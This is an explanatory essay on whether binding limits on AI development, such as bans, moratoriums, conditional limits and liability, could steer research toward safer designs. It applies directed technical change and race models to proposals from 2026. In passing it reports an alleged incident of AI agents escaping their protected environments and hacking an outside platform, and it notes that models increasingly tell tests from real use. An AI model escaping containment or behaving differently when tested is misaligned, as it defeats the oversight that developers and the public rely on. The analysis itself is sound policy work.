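# Can Binding Ethical Limits on AI Development Redirect Research Toward Safer Technical Paths?

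## What binding limits on AI development are and how they could change research

A binding limit on AI development is a restriction on research or development that someone other than the developer can enforce, such as a law, a condition on funding or a court order. Several proposals for limits appeared in the autumn of 2026. Two members of the US Congress unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop five developers from building more capable systems. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the developer OpenAI, proposed that the industry agree on ceilings for its companies' models and keep to them until safety work catches up. Some supporters hope that limits will do more than slow development, because researchers may find a safer technical path if the law closes the one they are on. Sceptics expect researchers to choose a less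 safe path or continue their work elsewhere.

A company's own promise is not a binding limit. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside safety checks. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the accord sets no mandatory timeline and no sanction. A signatory that ignores it therefore risks little beyond its reputation.

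### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers build it in stages, and a limit can apply to any of them. They first collect, clean and filter an immense amount of text and other data from across the internet. They then begin training with a stage called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. When a prediction is wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers judge the result by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

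Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine in post-training. The most important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well on tasks or that human raters prefer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Finally, the developer adds tools and safety filters and deploys the system, sometimes only inside the company.

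Regulators can limit some stages of AI development more easily than others. Pretraining needs so much data and computing power that it is particularly sensitive to policies on access to either, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Reinforcement learning has needed less computing power, and a growing share of recent progress has come from post-training and from giving models more computing time to answer. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore leave developers other ways to make models more capable.

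### What a limit restricts and how it binds

Limits on training inputs restrict the data or computing power that goes into a model. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026), and US export controls on advanced chips restrict access to computing power. Limits on methods forbid particular ways of developing AI. One of the two orders that the California plaintiffs want would stop developers from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. The other would limit capability by freezing it at the level of each defendant's best system on the day of filing. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases both requests on danger to the public, and opens with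 an allegation that hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform. Limits on purpose restrict what people do with a model, however its developer made it. For example, the EU's AI Act bans social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour.

The target of a limit determines what research remains legal. If a law bans one input or method, developers can substitute others to build an equally capable model. A cap on capability prohibits models above a set level however they are built, so developers can only pursue other goals, for example making models cheaper, more reliable or better understood at the permitted level. Limits on purpose affect research indirectly, by shrinking the market for one application.

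Limits also differ in their legal instrument. Prohibition is the bluntest. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The same bill includes a moratorium, which would pause the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. A funding condition leaves the work legal but withholds money from it. The EU set up its research fund Horizon Europe in 2021 to pay for projects, including AI projects, that focus exclusively on civil applications. Liability makes developers pay for harm afterwards instead of forbidding the work in advance. US courts have yet to settle whether training on copyrighted works is lawful, as Giella (2026) explains in *How the next Congress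 will tackle AI copyright questions*, so developers who train on them run a legal risk of unknown size.

The remaining instrument is the conditional limit, which lifts once developers reach a stated safety milestone. Pachocki proposes this kind of limit in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the present tools that read a model's written-out reasoning. It is unclear whether this commitment would bind anyone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki named no adjudicator.

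A moratorium and a conditional limit give researchers different reasons to act, even when they restrict the same work. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end when officials finished writing rules, and developers could do little through their research to speed that up. A conditional limit ends when developers reach a safety milestone, so they can shorten the wait by solving the safety problem. This incentive exists only if the milestone is hard to fake and researchers have some prospect of reaching it, since a limit with a milestone that nobody knows how to reach amounts to a prohibition.

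### Four possible results

Suppose the California court did bar AI systems from directing AI research. Developers might build tools that let human scientists understand and choose each experiment, and reach much the same results with less risk of losing control. This would be a safer substitute, meaning a different technical route to much the same end that causes less of the harm at issue. Developers might instead employ people to approve thousands of experiments a day without reading them. This would be harmful substitution, in which a restricted method is replaced by one that is as harmful or worse. The literature on chemicals calls this regrettable substitution. Research might also continue along the old path more slowly, which is delay, or a laboratory beyond the court's reach might do the forbidden work, which is relocation.

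One limit can produce several of these effects together. Larsen and colleagues favour a cap on pretraining loss because they expect it to slow the growth of capabilities. They also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case the cap would steer effort towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, according to Anthropic's analysis as reported by Lorica. Companies would meanwhile keep discovering better pretraining methods that they were not allowed to use. This unused progress, called an overhang, can cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the limit ends. Someone could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere, in which case the cap would relocate some development as well as delay it.

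Delay can still be useful. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before, and that regulators might avoid the jump altogether by lifting the limit gradually. But the extra time helps only to the extent that people spend it on safety work.

### Ethically acceptable and safer are different things

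An ethical limit is a restriction that someone imposes because an input, method or aim is wrong or unacceptably risky, however useful it may be. Wrongs and risks often occur together, but addressing one does not necessarily address the other. A developer who replaces pirated novels with licensed ones stops wronging the novelists, but the new model may be just as good at writing malware as the old one. A developer who removes laboratory instructions for dangerous pathogens from the training data may make the model less useful to a terrorist, although the presence of those instructions wronged no one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that careful data curation can reduce both copyright and privacy violations and the dangerous knowledge in models.

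The two aims can conflict. A company that read all its customers' private conversations would catch more misuse, but many people would think it was wrong to do so.

The difference between acceptable and safe research affects how precedents can be used. In 2001, the US limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells (cells taken from early human embryos that can become any cell type of the body) in response to a moral objection to destroying embryos. Any substitute the limit encouraged is therefore evidence about acceptable research, and is evidence about safe research only by analogy. A claim that limits "worked" in some field should specify whether they were meant to make research acceptable or safe.

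### The optimistic and the sceptical claims

The optimistic argument is that developers follow whichever route to a capable model is cheapest and furthest along. Safer designs may lag behind merely because few people have worked on them, and they will keep lagging as long as the leading route is more profitable. A binding limit changes which route is profitable, and because it applies to all competitors, a company can spend money on a safer design without losing the market to a less careful rival. If the limit is conditional, the most commercially driven developers have the strongest reason to fund safety research, since they have the most to gain from the next model. On this view, a limit need not reduce total invention much, and it may produce a safer technology that stays ahead after the limit ends.

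Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, propose a more patient version in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build the capacity for a global halt on frontier AI, which would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. A more mature field could then develop the technology cautiously. They say the necessary understanding might take decades of dedicated research, and they count slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks.

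Sceptics reply that developers want capability and that a rule can restrict only specific inputs, methods or scores, so a developer who loses one will switch to the nearest legal alternative. Nobody chose that alternative for its safety, and it may be less well understood than the method it replaces. Sceptics also argue that conscientious organisations will obey the rule and fall behind, leaving the developers least interested in safety in the lead. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports limits on AI but accepts part of this argument, holding that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them and that American rules would be symbolic at best without matching ones in China and Europe.

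Technical change has strengthened the sceptics' case on relocation. Through distillation, a developer can cheaply acquire much of a stronger "teacher" model's ability by training a "student" model on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones. Methods for spreading a training run over many data centres have also reduced the need for one huge, visible facility. But distillation only helps imitators catch up and cannot by itself advance the frontier, so they would have nothing newer to copy if a limit covered every frontier developer. The limit would be much weaker if it missed one or two of those developers.

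### Why the question needs a counterfactual

Claiming that a limit redirected research means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the limit. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, and using the situation before the limit in its place can be badly misleading because AI research changes so quickly.

OpenAI's own figures illustrate how misleading a before-and-after comparison of a limit can be. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026 onwards. If a government had restricted pretraining that February and halved the new pace to 0.078 a year, the comparison would show progress running about three and a half times as fast under the restriction as before it. Critics would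 say the policy had backfired, even though it had halved the progress that would otherwise have occurred.

A limit's effect on the direction of research is as easy to misjudge as its effect on speed. Developers were already getting a growing share of their gains from post-training before anyone proposed a cap on pretraining loss. If a cap came into force and reinforcement learning then grew, some of that growth would have happened anyway, so counting all of it as substitution would overstate the cap's effect.

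An evaluator would have to compare four things with what would have happened without the limit: how much research people do, which methods they work on, where they do it and how dangerous the results are. Each of the limit's four possible effects, if it occurred alone, would produce a different pattern in these measurements.

| Result | Amount of research | Direction | Place | Danger of what researchers build |
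|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer substitute | Roughly unchanged | Moves to another method | Unchanged | Falls |
| Harmful substitution | Roughly unchanged | Moves to another method | Unchanged | Stays the same or rises |
| Delay | Falls for a time | Unchanged | Unchanged | Much the same, but arrives later |
| Relocation | Falls at home, rises elsewhere | Unchanged | Moves | Stays the same, or rises if oversight is weaker |

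The first two rows differ only in the last column, which is the hardest to fill in for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's real-world risk, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. An evaluator might prove that a limit had moved researchers from one method to another and still be unable to tell whether anyone was safer.

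The other columns are also hard to fill in. Outsiders know little about how companies develop their most advanced models, especially those kept inside the company. There is also no obvious comparison group, because only a few developers work at the frontier and they compete for the same customers and staff, so a limit on one affects the prospects of the rest. A rival not bound by the limit might speed up because of it. A study that used this rival to estimate how fast the bound developer would have moved without the limit would then overstate how much the limit slowed that developer.

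## Economic theory: how a limit changes which technology gets researched

Nobody can observe the research that would have happened without a limit, but economists can model it. Their theory of directed technical change, which they have used mainly to study wages and climate policy, describes how prices, market size and policy determine which technologies people research. In the climate models, clean technologies such as solar power compete with dirty ones such as coal. With some care, the same reasoning applies to a restricted way of building AI and a safer substitute for it.

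### From Hicks to directed technical change

The idea goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in relative prices spurs invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". If wages rise, for example, inventors look for machines that save labour.

*Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) describes the problems economists met in the 1960s when they tried to model this mathematically. They assumed that a firm must trade off inventions that save one input against inventions that save another, and that it picks the mix that cuts its current costs fastest. They could not explain why a firm maximising its profits over time would do this. Also, if a firm chooses its technology as well as its inputs, doubling everything more than doubles its output, so the standard theory of competitive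 firms no longer works. Growth theorists resolved these problems around 1990 by building models in which inventors earn monopoly profits from their inventions.

In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) separated two forces that influence what inventors work on. The price effect draws them towards whatever is scarce and therefore expensive, as Hicks expected. The market-size effect draws them towards whatever is abundant, because an invention that works with it has more buyers. Acemoglu pointed out that Hicks and the economists of the 1960s had left out market size. This omission matters for limits on technology because, if only prices counted, a neglected safer design would attract inventors by being scarce, and the market would correct the neglect by itself. The market-size effect instead draws inventors away from the neglected design and towards more widely used ones.

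### A model with a clean path and a dirty path

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied the theory to climate policy. In the model, firms make goods from a clean input and a dirty one, and only the dirty input harms the environment. Each input needs its own machines. In every period, a fixed number of scientists choose whether to work on clean machines or dirty ones. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage and earns the monopoly profit from it for one period.

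Scientists choose the research they expect to earn more from, which depends on their chance of success and three other effects. The price effect favors the input made with worse machines, because it costs more to make and sells at a higher price, so a better machine for making it is worth more. The market-size effect favors the input that employs more workers, because it needs more machines. The productivity effect favors the input made with better machines, because scientists build on earlier work and a 10% improvement adds more to a machine that is already good.

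Acemoglu and colleagues then solve for prices and employment, which leaves a short formula:

reward for clean research ÷ reward for dirty research ≈ (A_c / A_d)^(−φ), where φ = (1 − α)(1 − ε)

A_c and A_d are the average quality of clean and dirty machines, so A_c / A_d measures how advanced the clean path is compared with the dirty one. α is the share of income that goes to machines. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily users can replace one input with the other. The two inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements, meaning that users need both, if it is below 1.

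The exact version multiplies this by the ratio of scientists' chances of success on the two paths and by a correction for the size of one period's improvement. The short version assumes the chances are equal and omits the correction, which is about 3% with an elasticity of 3 and the growth rate used in the paper's simulations.

When ε is above 1, φ is negative and the exponent −φ is positive, so research on whichever path is behind earns less. Scientists therefore keep improving the leading path, which widens its lead and makes the other path even less attractive. This path dependence can arise even if no one prefers the dirty technology. It requires only that each scientist ignore how today's work would help later scientists on the neglected path.

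### How hard a government has to push

Acemoglu and colleagues set α at one third and tried elasticities (ε) of 3 and 10. With ε = 3, φ is 2/3 × (−2), or −4/3. If the safer path is half as advanced as the restricted one, the price effect doubles the relative reward for safer research and the productivity effect halves it. These cancel, leaving only the market size effect of 0.5^(4/3), or about 0.40. Research on the safer path therefore earns about 40% as much as research on the restricted path, and policy must raise its relative reward about 2.5 times to draw scientists over.

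| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Relative reward for safer research | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.26 times |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 0.016 | 64 times |

The push has to be larger when substitution is easier. When users can switch freely, nearly all of them buy the better product, so an inventor working on the worse one has hardly any customers. In practice, a high elasticity often goes with a small gap, because a large gap would already have wiped out the weaker product. Acemoglu and colleagues worked backwards from actual fuel use and found a smaller gap between clean and dirty technology when they assumed a higher elasticity.

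They did not estimate the elasticity even for energy, and a figure for AI would be guesswork. The comparison doesn't need one, because the cancellation leaves only market size, so the relative reward is roughly the ratio of the two paths' sales. If a safer AI design had a twentieth of the sales of the restricted one, its relative reward would have to rise about twentyfold to match, whatever the elasticity. For a design with no customers, a modest incentive would do almost nothing.

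### When a temporary limit is enough

Path dependence also works in favour of a safer path once that path is ahead. Suppose a government bans further research on the old path, which stands still, while the safer one improves by 40% a year. With an elasticity of 3, the reward that researchers would face on the day the ban ended depends on how long it had lasted:

| Length of ban | Level of the safer path (old path = 1) | Relative reward for safer research |
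|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 year | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 2 years | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 3 years | 1.37 | 1.52 |

If the ban ended after one year, researchers would immediately return to the old path, and the ban would have achieved little beyond some delay. If it ended after three years, they would stay on the new path without any further policy. If it ended after two years, they could either return or stay, because each scientist's best choice would depend on what the others did.

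The table assumes that the old path stops improving, which isn't true if there is an overhang. If unused discoveries would improve the banned method by 20% a year, the safer path needs about four and a half years to catch up instead of two. A temporary limit that bans the use of a method without slowing research into it may therefore end before the safer path catches up.

People may keep using the old technology even if researchers stay on the safer path. Better clean machines make the economy richer, which may raise demand for the dirty input too. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a temporary push can prevent disaster only if the elasticity ε is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is one third, and the environment is healthy enough at the start to survive the transition. Below that threshold, use of the dirty input keeps growing even though nobody improves it. At an elasticity of 1.2,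 with clean technology improving by 40% a year, it would grow by about 7% a year in the long run, so a government would have to restrict it permanently.

If the two inputs are complements, the economy cannot grow without using more of the dirty input, so the only way to avoid disaster is to stop growth.

### How much delay a switch causes

A safer path that is half as advanced as the banned one and improves by 40% a year needs about two years to reach the level the banned path had at the time of the ban, since 0.5 × 1.4² is 0.98. But if the banned path would also have improved by 40% a year, users stay about two years behind where they would have been for as long as both rates hold. The lag disappears only if the safer path improves faster. At 60% a year, it would overtake where the banned path would have been after a little over five years.

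Users lose less if a limit applies to new research and leaves existing products on the market. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate how long the economy would then take to match the growth that dirty research would have produced in one period. With the same gap and growth rates, an elasticity of 3 and a period of one year, their formula gives two years. If the safer path is a quarter as advanced, it gives about three and a half years before rounding up.

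Waiting before imposing a limit makes the switch harder. If the old path improves by 40% a year and nobody works on the safer one, a twofold gap becomes nearly fourfold within two years. The relative reward for working on the safer path must then increase 6.2 times instead of 2.5 times, and catching up takes about four years instead of two. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. In the paper's climate simulations, the cost of waiting ten years ranged from 8.5% of consumption, with a high elasticity and almost no discounting of the future, to 0.04%, with a lower elasticity and a higher discount rate.

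### A ban, a subsidy, or both

A tax on the dirty input and a subsidy for clean research both raise the relative reward for clean research. A subsidy at rate q multiplies that reward by 1 + q, and a tax at rate τ multiplies it by (1 + τ)^ε, where ε is the elasticity. In the example with an elasticity of 3, a subsidy would have to add about 150% to the profits from safer research to match the effect of a 36% tax on the restricted product. Adding a 20% tax would reduce the necessary subsidy to about 46%.

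A ban on research is like a tax that takes all the profit from it. In the model, a ban moves all scientists to the safer technology, because their number is fixed and they have only two things to work on. Real researchers can move to an unrelated field, and investors can take their money elsewhere. To the extent that they do, a ban alone slows the old path without speeding up the safer one. A research ban also leaves existing products in use, so they continue to cause harm. Banning the products would end that harm at once, but users would lose them before they had a good replacement.

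A subsidy alone, by contrast, moves researchers to the clean path if it is large enough, but it doesn't limit the harm from dirty production in the meantime.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the best policy combines a tax, which reduces present harm, with a research subsidy, which redirects future research. A government relying on the tax alone would have to set it very high. In one simulation, the initial tax was 40 times as high as under the combined policy. Across the four cases they ran, omitting the subsidy cost between 1% and 3% of consumption. For AI, this suggests that a government that restricts one way of building models should also support work on another, for example with grants or computing time. Of the limits proposed in the autumn of 2026, Pachocki's conditional one comes closest because it rewards safety research.

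### When only one country acts

Suppose a country hosts 60% of the world's restricted research and bans it. If 30% of that work moves abroad and the rest stops, the relocated work equals 18% of the original world total. Together with the 40% that was already abroad, that leaves 58% of the original total. The ban therefore cuts restricted research by 42%, compared with 60% if none had moved. Total danger would rise only if the relocated work were more than 3.3 times as dangerous abroad as it was at home.

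The ban could also fail if foreign developers expanded their work in response, a possibility the arithmetic leaves out. They would have to roughly double their work to cancel the 42% drop. Two-country versions of the clean and dirty model show how a limit in one country could cause such an expansion.

*Environmental Policy and Directed Technical Change in a Global Economy* (Hemous, 2013) models a world divided into a North that acts on climate and a South that does not. A carbon tax in the North makes polluting goods such as metals and chemicals more expensive to produce there, so their world price rises and the South makes more of them. Southern scientists move into these industries because they have become more profitable, and mostly improve dirty technology because it is already more advanced there than clean technology. In the North, these industries shrink and become too small a market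 to attract much clean research. In the simulations, no combination of Northern taxes on pollution and dirty research could delay an environmental disaster that arrived after 50 years. Without trade between the two regions, the same kind of policy could hold it off for 85 years. The published version, *The dynamic impact of unilateral environmental policies* (Hemous, 2016), also finds that a carbon tax in one country alone increases innovation in the polluting sector abroad.

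The North can succeed if it temporarily subsidises clean research and taxes trade in polluting goods. It then becomes so good at making these goods cleanly that the South gives up making them. Hemous puts the cost at about 25% of world consumption, compared with 6% if both regions act together.

Other versions of the model differ on how much one country can achieve. An early version of *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) found that regulation in the North alone might be enough if clean and dirty inputs were easy enough to substitute. *The environment and directed technical change in a North–South model* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Hemous, 2014) set stricter conditions, requiring that the two regions not trade and that the South copy the North's technology. Trade can remove the South's reason to copy clean technology, because the South may specialise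 entirely in dirty production. In *The Unilateral Implementation of a Sustainable Growth Path with Directed Technical Change* (van den Bijgaart, 2015), if the countries outside the agreement do most of the innovating, the participants have to move clean production to those countries.

AI resembles the worrying cases because a company can sell access to a model across borders almost instantly. A country that restricted its own developers but let its citizens buy any foreign model would lose its market to foreign developers. The equivalent of Hemous's trade tax would be a rule that applies to every model sold in the country, wherever its developer trained it. AI is more hopeful in how quickly its methods spread. When Hemous lets knowledge spread between the regions, clean technology from the North can eventually shift Southern research towards the clean path as well. Developers elsewhere might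 similarly copy a safer AI design, but they would have little reason to do so unless it was also competitive.

### The Porter hypothesis

So far, redirecting research has always cost something in the short run, but Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed in 1991 that it need not. Porter and Claas van der Linde developed the argument in 1995, saying that well-designed environmental rules prompt firms to innovate and that the gains can cover part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it. They argued that pollution is often a sign of waste, and that managers overlook ways to reduce it until a rule forces them to look. Firms that comply early may also gain an advantage if other countries adopt similar rules later.

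Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same year that if a cleaner process saved money, most firms would adopt it without being regulated. Individual success stories show only that regulation sometimes pays for itself, not that it usually does. Economists now commonly separate a weak form of the hypothesis, that regulation stimulates some innovation, from a strong form, that regulated firms end up better off.

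The 2012 model supports the weak form, because its policies are meant to move scientists from dirty to clean research. It can also support the strong form, even though growth slows while the clean path catches up. Path dependence can leave an economy stuck on a path that is ahead today but has less potential. If scientists are more likely to succeed on the clean path, the economy grows faster after the switch than it would have without it, and the gains eventually exceed the early losses, even without counting environmental benefits. Individual firms would not make this switch themselves, because most of the gains would go to later inventors. This is a better argument for Porter's conclusion than the claim that managers overlook easy savings.

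A regulator can also cause this kind of lock-in. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to favour the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the world market, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. A limit that permits only today's best-understood AI methods could similarly lock in those methods, even if others might prove safer.

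For AI, the Porter hypothesis would mean that safer systems also turn out to be better products. This is plausible in some cases. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that developers competing to sell better coding assistants may produce more controllable AI as a by-product. But the critics' reply applies here too, because developers will make such safety improvements without a limit. A binding limit matters most for the improvements that customers will not pay for.

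### Where the theory fits AI badly

In the clean and dirty model, safety comes from using a different technology. Much work on AI safety instead tries to make the existing technology less dangerous, for example by monitoring a model or studying how it reaches its answers. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which research can either make machines more productive or make the same machines pollute less. Subsidies can still prevent disaster, but they have to be permanent, because no cleaner technology takes over the market and researchers go back to productivity as soon as the support stops. The subsidies also reduce long-run growth by taking scientists away from improving productivity. If AI safety is mostly of this kind, a temporary limit will not redirect research permanently.

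Safety research may depend on progress along the restricted path. Bryan and Teodoridis saw growing evidence in 2024 that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with their users' intentions. If so, a limit on model size could block the research that would have made large models safe. The two paths would then behave more like complements than substitutes, and this is the case in which redirection is least promising in theory.

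The theory also fits a ban on an input or a method better than a cap on capability. A cap restricts both paths, and the economists' model has no third activity for scientists to turn to, so it cannot predict what they would do.

The basic model assumes that knowledge stays on the path where scientists discovered it. AI researchers on different paths share chips, data and training techniques, which narrows the gap that a safer design has to close. Because of this sharing, progress on the safer design can also improve the banned one and add to the overhang. The model also assumes many small innovators, none of whom can affect the outcome alone. At the frontier of AI, a single developer could change the prospects of a different design for everyone by trying it, so a government might achieve a lot by persuading one company.

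The numbers assume a fixed supply of research effort, and relaxing that assumption changes them the most. AI systems increasingly take part in AI research, so as the leading path produces more capable systems, research on it can speed up. Suppose the old path would have doubled every year instead of improving by 40%. After two years it would have reached four times its original level, while a safer path still improving by 40% a year would only just have reached that original level. A foreign rival that ignored the ban would then be about four times as advanced as the developers who obeyed it, instead of twice.

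The same feedback could help the safer path if researchers can use existing models to work on it. If the safer path's level then doubled every year, it would reach the old path's level in one year instead of two. A limit that stops the training of stronger models but lets researchers keep using current ones would allow this work. The order that the California plaintiffs want against AI-directed research might not, because it would cover any safer design that was also meant to be more capable.

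## Economic theory: rules for technologies whose harms are uncertain

In the clean and dirty technology model, everyone knows from the start which input does the damage, so a government only has to decide how hard to push researchers away from it. AI regulators lack that knowledge. A design that looks safer today might prove harmful once millions of people use it, and a limit that pushed researchers towards it would have made things worse. AI developers also race each other for the same market.

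### How a race changes the problem

Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which a catastrophe at any lab would cost every lab everything. A lab that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market but bears only part of the risk it adds. In his example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule set in their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the example only illustrates how large the effect of racing could be. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

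Racing isn't inevitable, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that risk a disaster whenever the leader's capabilities get ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader holds back voluntarily because a disaster would end its own profits. At intermediate levels, either pattern can sustain itself. Firms in this model care only about their profits, so a risk too low to slow them down could still be unacceptable to everyone else. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, which suggests a disclosure rule might slow a race without any cap.

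In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A limit that puts some developers behind their rivals might therefore tempt them to neglect safety, though a laboratory game is weak evidence of how companies behave.

### Two paths, either of which may be harmful

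Joshua Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models the choice between two designs, A and B, when nobody knows whether either is harmful. Some industries are better suited to A and others to B. Successful research raises a design's quality by one step. Each design has the same probability of being harmful, which is at most one half, and people can find out only by using it. The longer they use a design widely without seeing harm, the more confident they become that it is safe. Gans assumes that the harm, if there is any, is worth between one and two steps of quality, so a harmful design is worth using only after two steps of progress.

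Suppose that A has advanced one step and turned out to be harmful, while B has not advanced at all. It seems obvious that most scientists should move to B. But another success with A would take it to two steps, where its benefits exceed its harm, while a success with B would produce a one-step design that might be harmful as well. If the harm is worth 1.2 steps and B has a 30% chance of being harmful, an improved A is worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and B is worth 1 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.64 on average. A planner who wanted the greatest total benefit would put most scientists on A. If the harm were worth 1.8 steps, A would be worth only 0.2 and B 0.46, so the planner would favour B. In general, with a harm worth H steps, the planner favours A if

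chance that B is harmful > (H − 1) / H

This threshold is about 17% for a harm of 1.2 steps and 44% for a harm of 1.8. Even above the threshold, the planner leaves some scientists on B, because the first few people on a neglected design achieve the most.

Gans calls this doubling down. It makes A useful enough to be worth the harm, without making it any safer. The argument therefore depends on the harm staying the same size as the technology improves, which is doubtful for AI, since a more capable system can usually do more damage. Gans also considers harm that grows in proportion to quality. In that case, a design that does more harm than good at first will always do so, however much it improves.

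### Liability compared with a ban

Gans then compares four ways a government could respond once people know that A is harmful. It could ban research on A, ban its use, tax its use by the amount of the harm, or make its developers and users pay for harm after it occurs. He finds that a research ban does worst. A ban on use does better, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and liability does at least as well as a tax.

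Banning research on A and banning its use both shift scientists to B, but a research ban lets people keep using the one-step version of A, which does more harm than good. A tax, like a ban on use, stops people from using that version, but it lets A return if research improves it enough to cover the tax, so some scientists keep working on A. This difference matters most if both designs are harmful, because banning the use of both leaves society with neither.

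Liability improves on a tax when, as with B, the harm is only a possibility. A government can hardly tax B for a harm that nobody has seen, so under a tax B's developers ignore the possibility and too many scientists work on B. Under liability, developers know they will have to pay if B turns out to be harmful, and they take that into account when they choose what to work on. There is some evidence from medical devices on whether real firms respond this way.

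The ranking only compares policies in which the government acts after use has revealed the harm, whereas many of the limits proposed for AI are meant to prevent harms that have not happened yet. Gans says a pre-emptive ban on an untested design may be worthwhile if harm is likely or severe, but he leaves it out of the ranking. He also assumes that governments keep their word. If scientists expected a ban on use to end as soon as A was good enough, they would have a reason to keep improving A during the ban. A temporary limit on AI could encourage an overhang in the same way.

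### When liability fails

If the harm outweighs two steps, a harmful design is not worth using even after the best research result possible in the model. Gans accepts that this strengthens the case for a ban.

Severe harm also weakens liability, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer expects to lose only 1% of its worth, or $1 billion. Liability then provides a hundredth of the incentive it should. Gans allows for a mild version of this problem by capping the penalty at what the technology earns. Since the harm in his model is never more than twice the value of a one-step design, a firm can always pay for at least half the harm, and liability still does at least as well as a tax. He also assumes that developers and users both pay. If a court held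 only one of them liable, less money would be available for damages.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that an insurer charges a risky firm more, so the firm pays for the risk in advance. The law has to require the insurance because a firm that could never pay its victims has no reason to buy it. Studies of environmental liability have found that this problem occurs and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But an insurer's assets are limited too, so it could not cover $10 trillion.

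Victims must also be able to prove who harmed them. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes legal scholars who prefer regulation in advance to lawsuits because AI harms can go unnoticed or be hard to measure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that rules written in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in use, but acknowledges that people harmed by AI have trouble getting the evidence they need. Uncertainty about harm therefore weakens both regulation and lawsuits, since regulators may restrict the wrong design and courts may never identify the right defendant.

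### Gradual adoption

Gans leaves irreversible harm to future work, but it is central to Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and an industry already using it may then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. An industry should switch when

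gain from switching now > p × r × k × L

Here p is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, r is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and k is the chance that the industry could not switch back. L is the loss if it couldn't, including the continuing damage and the output the industry would have produced with the old technology.

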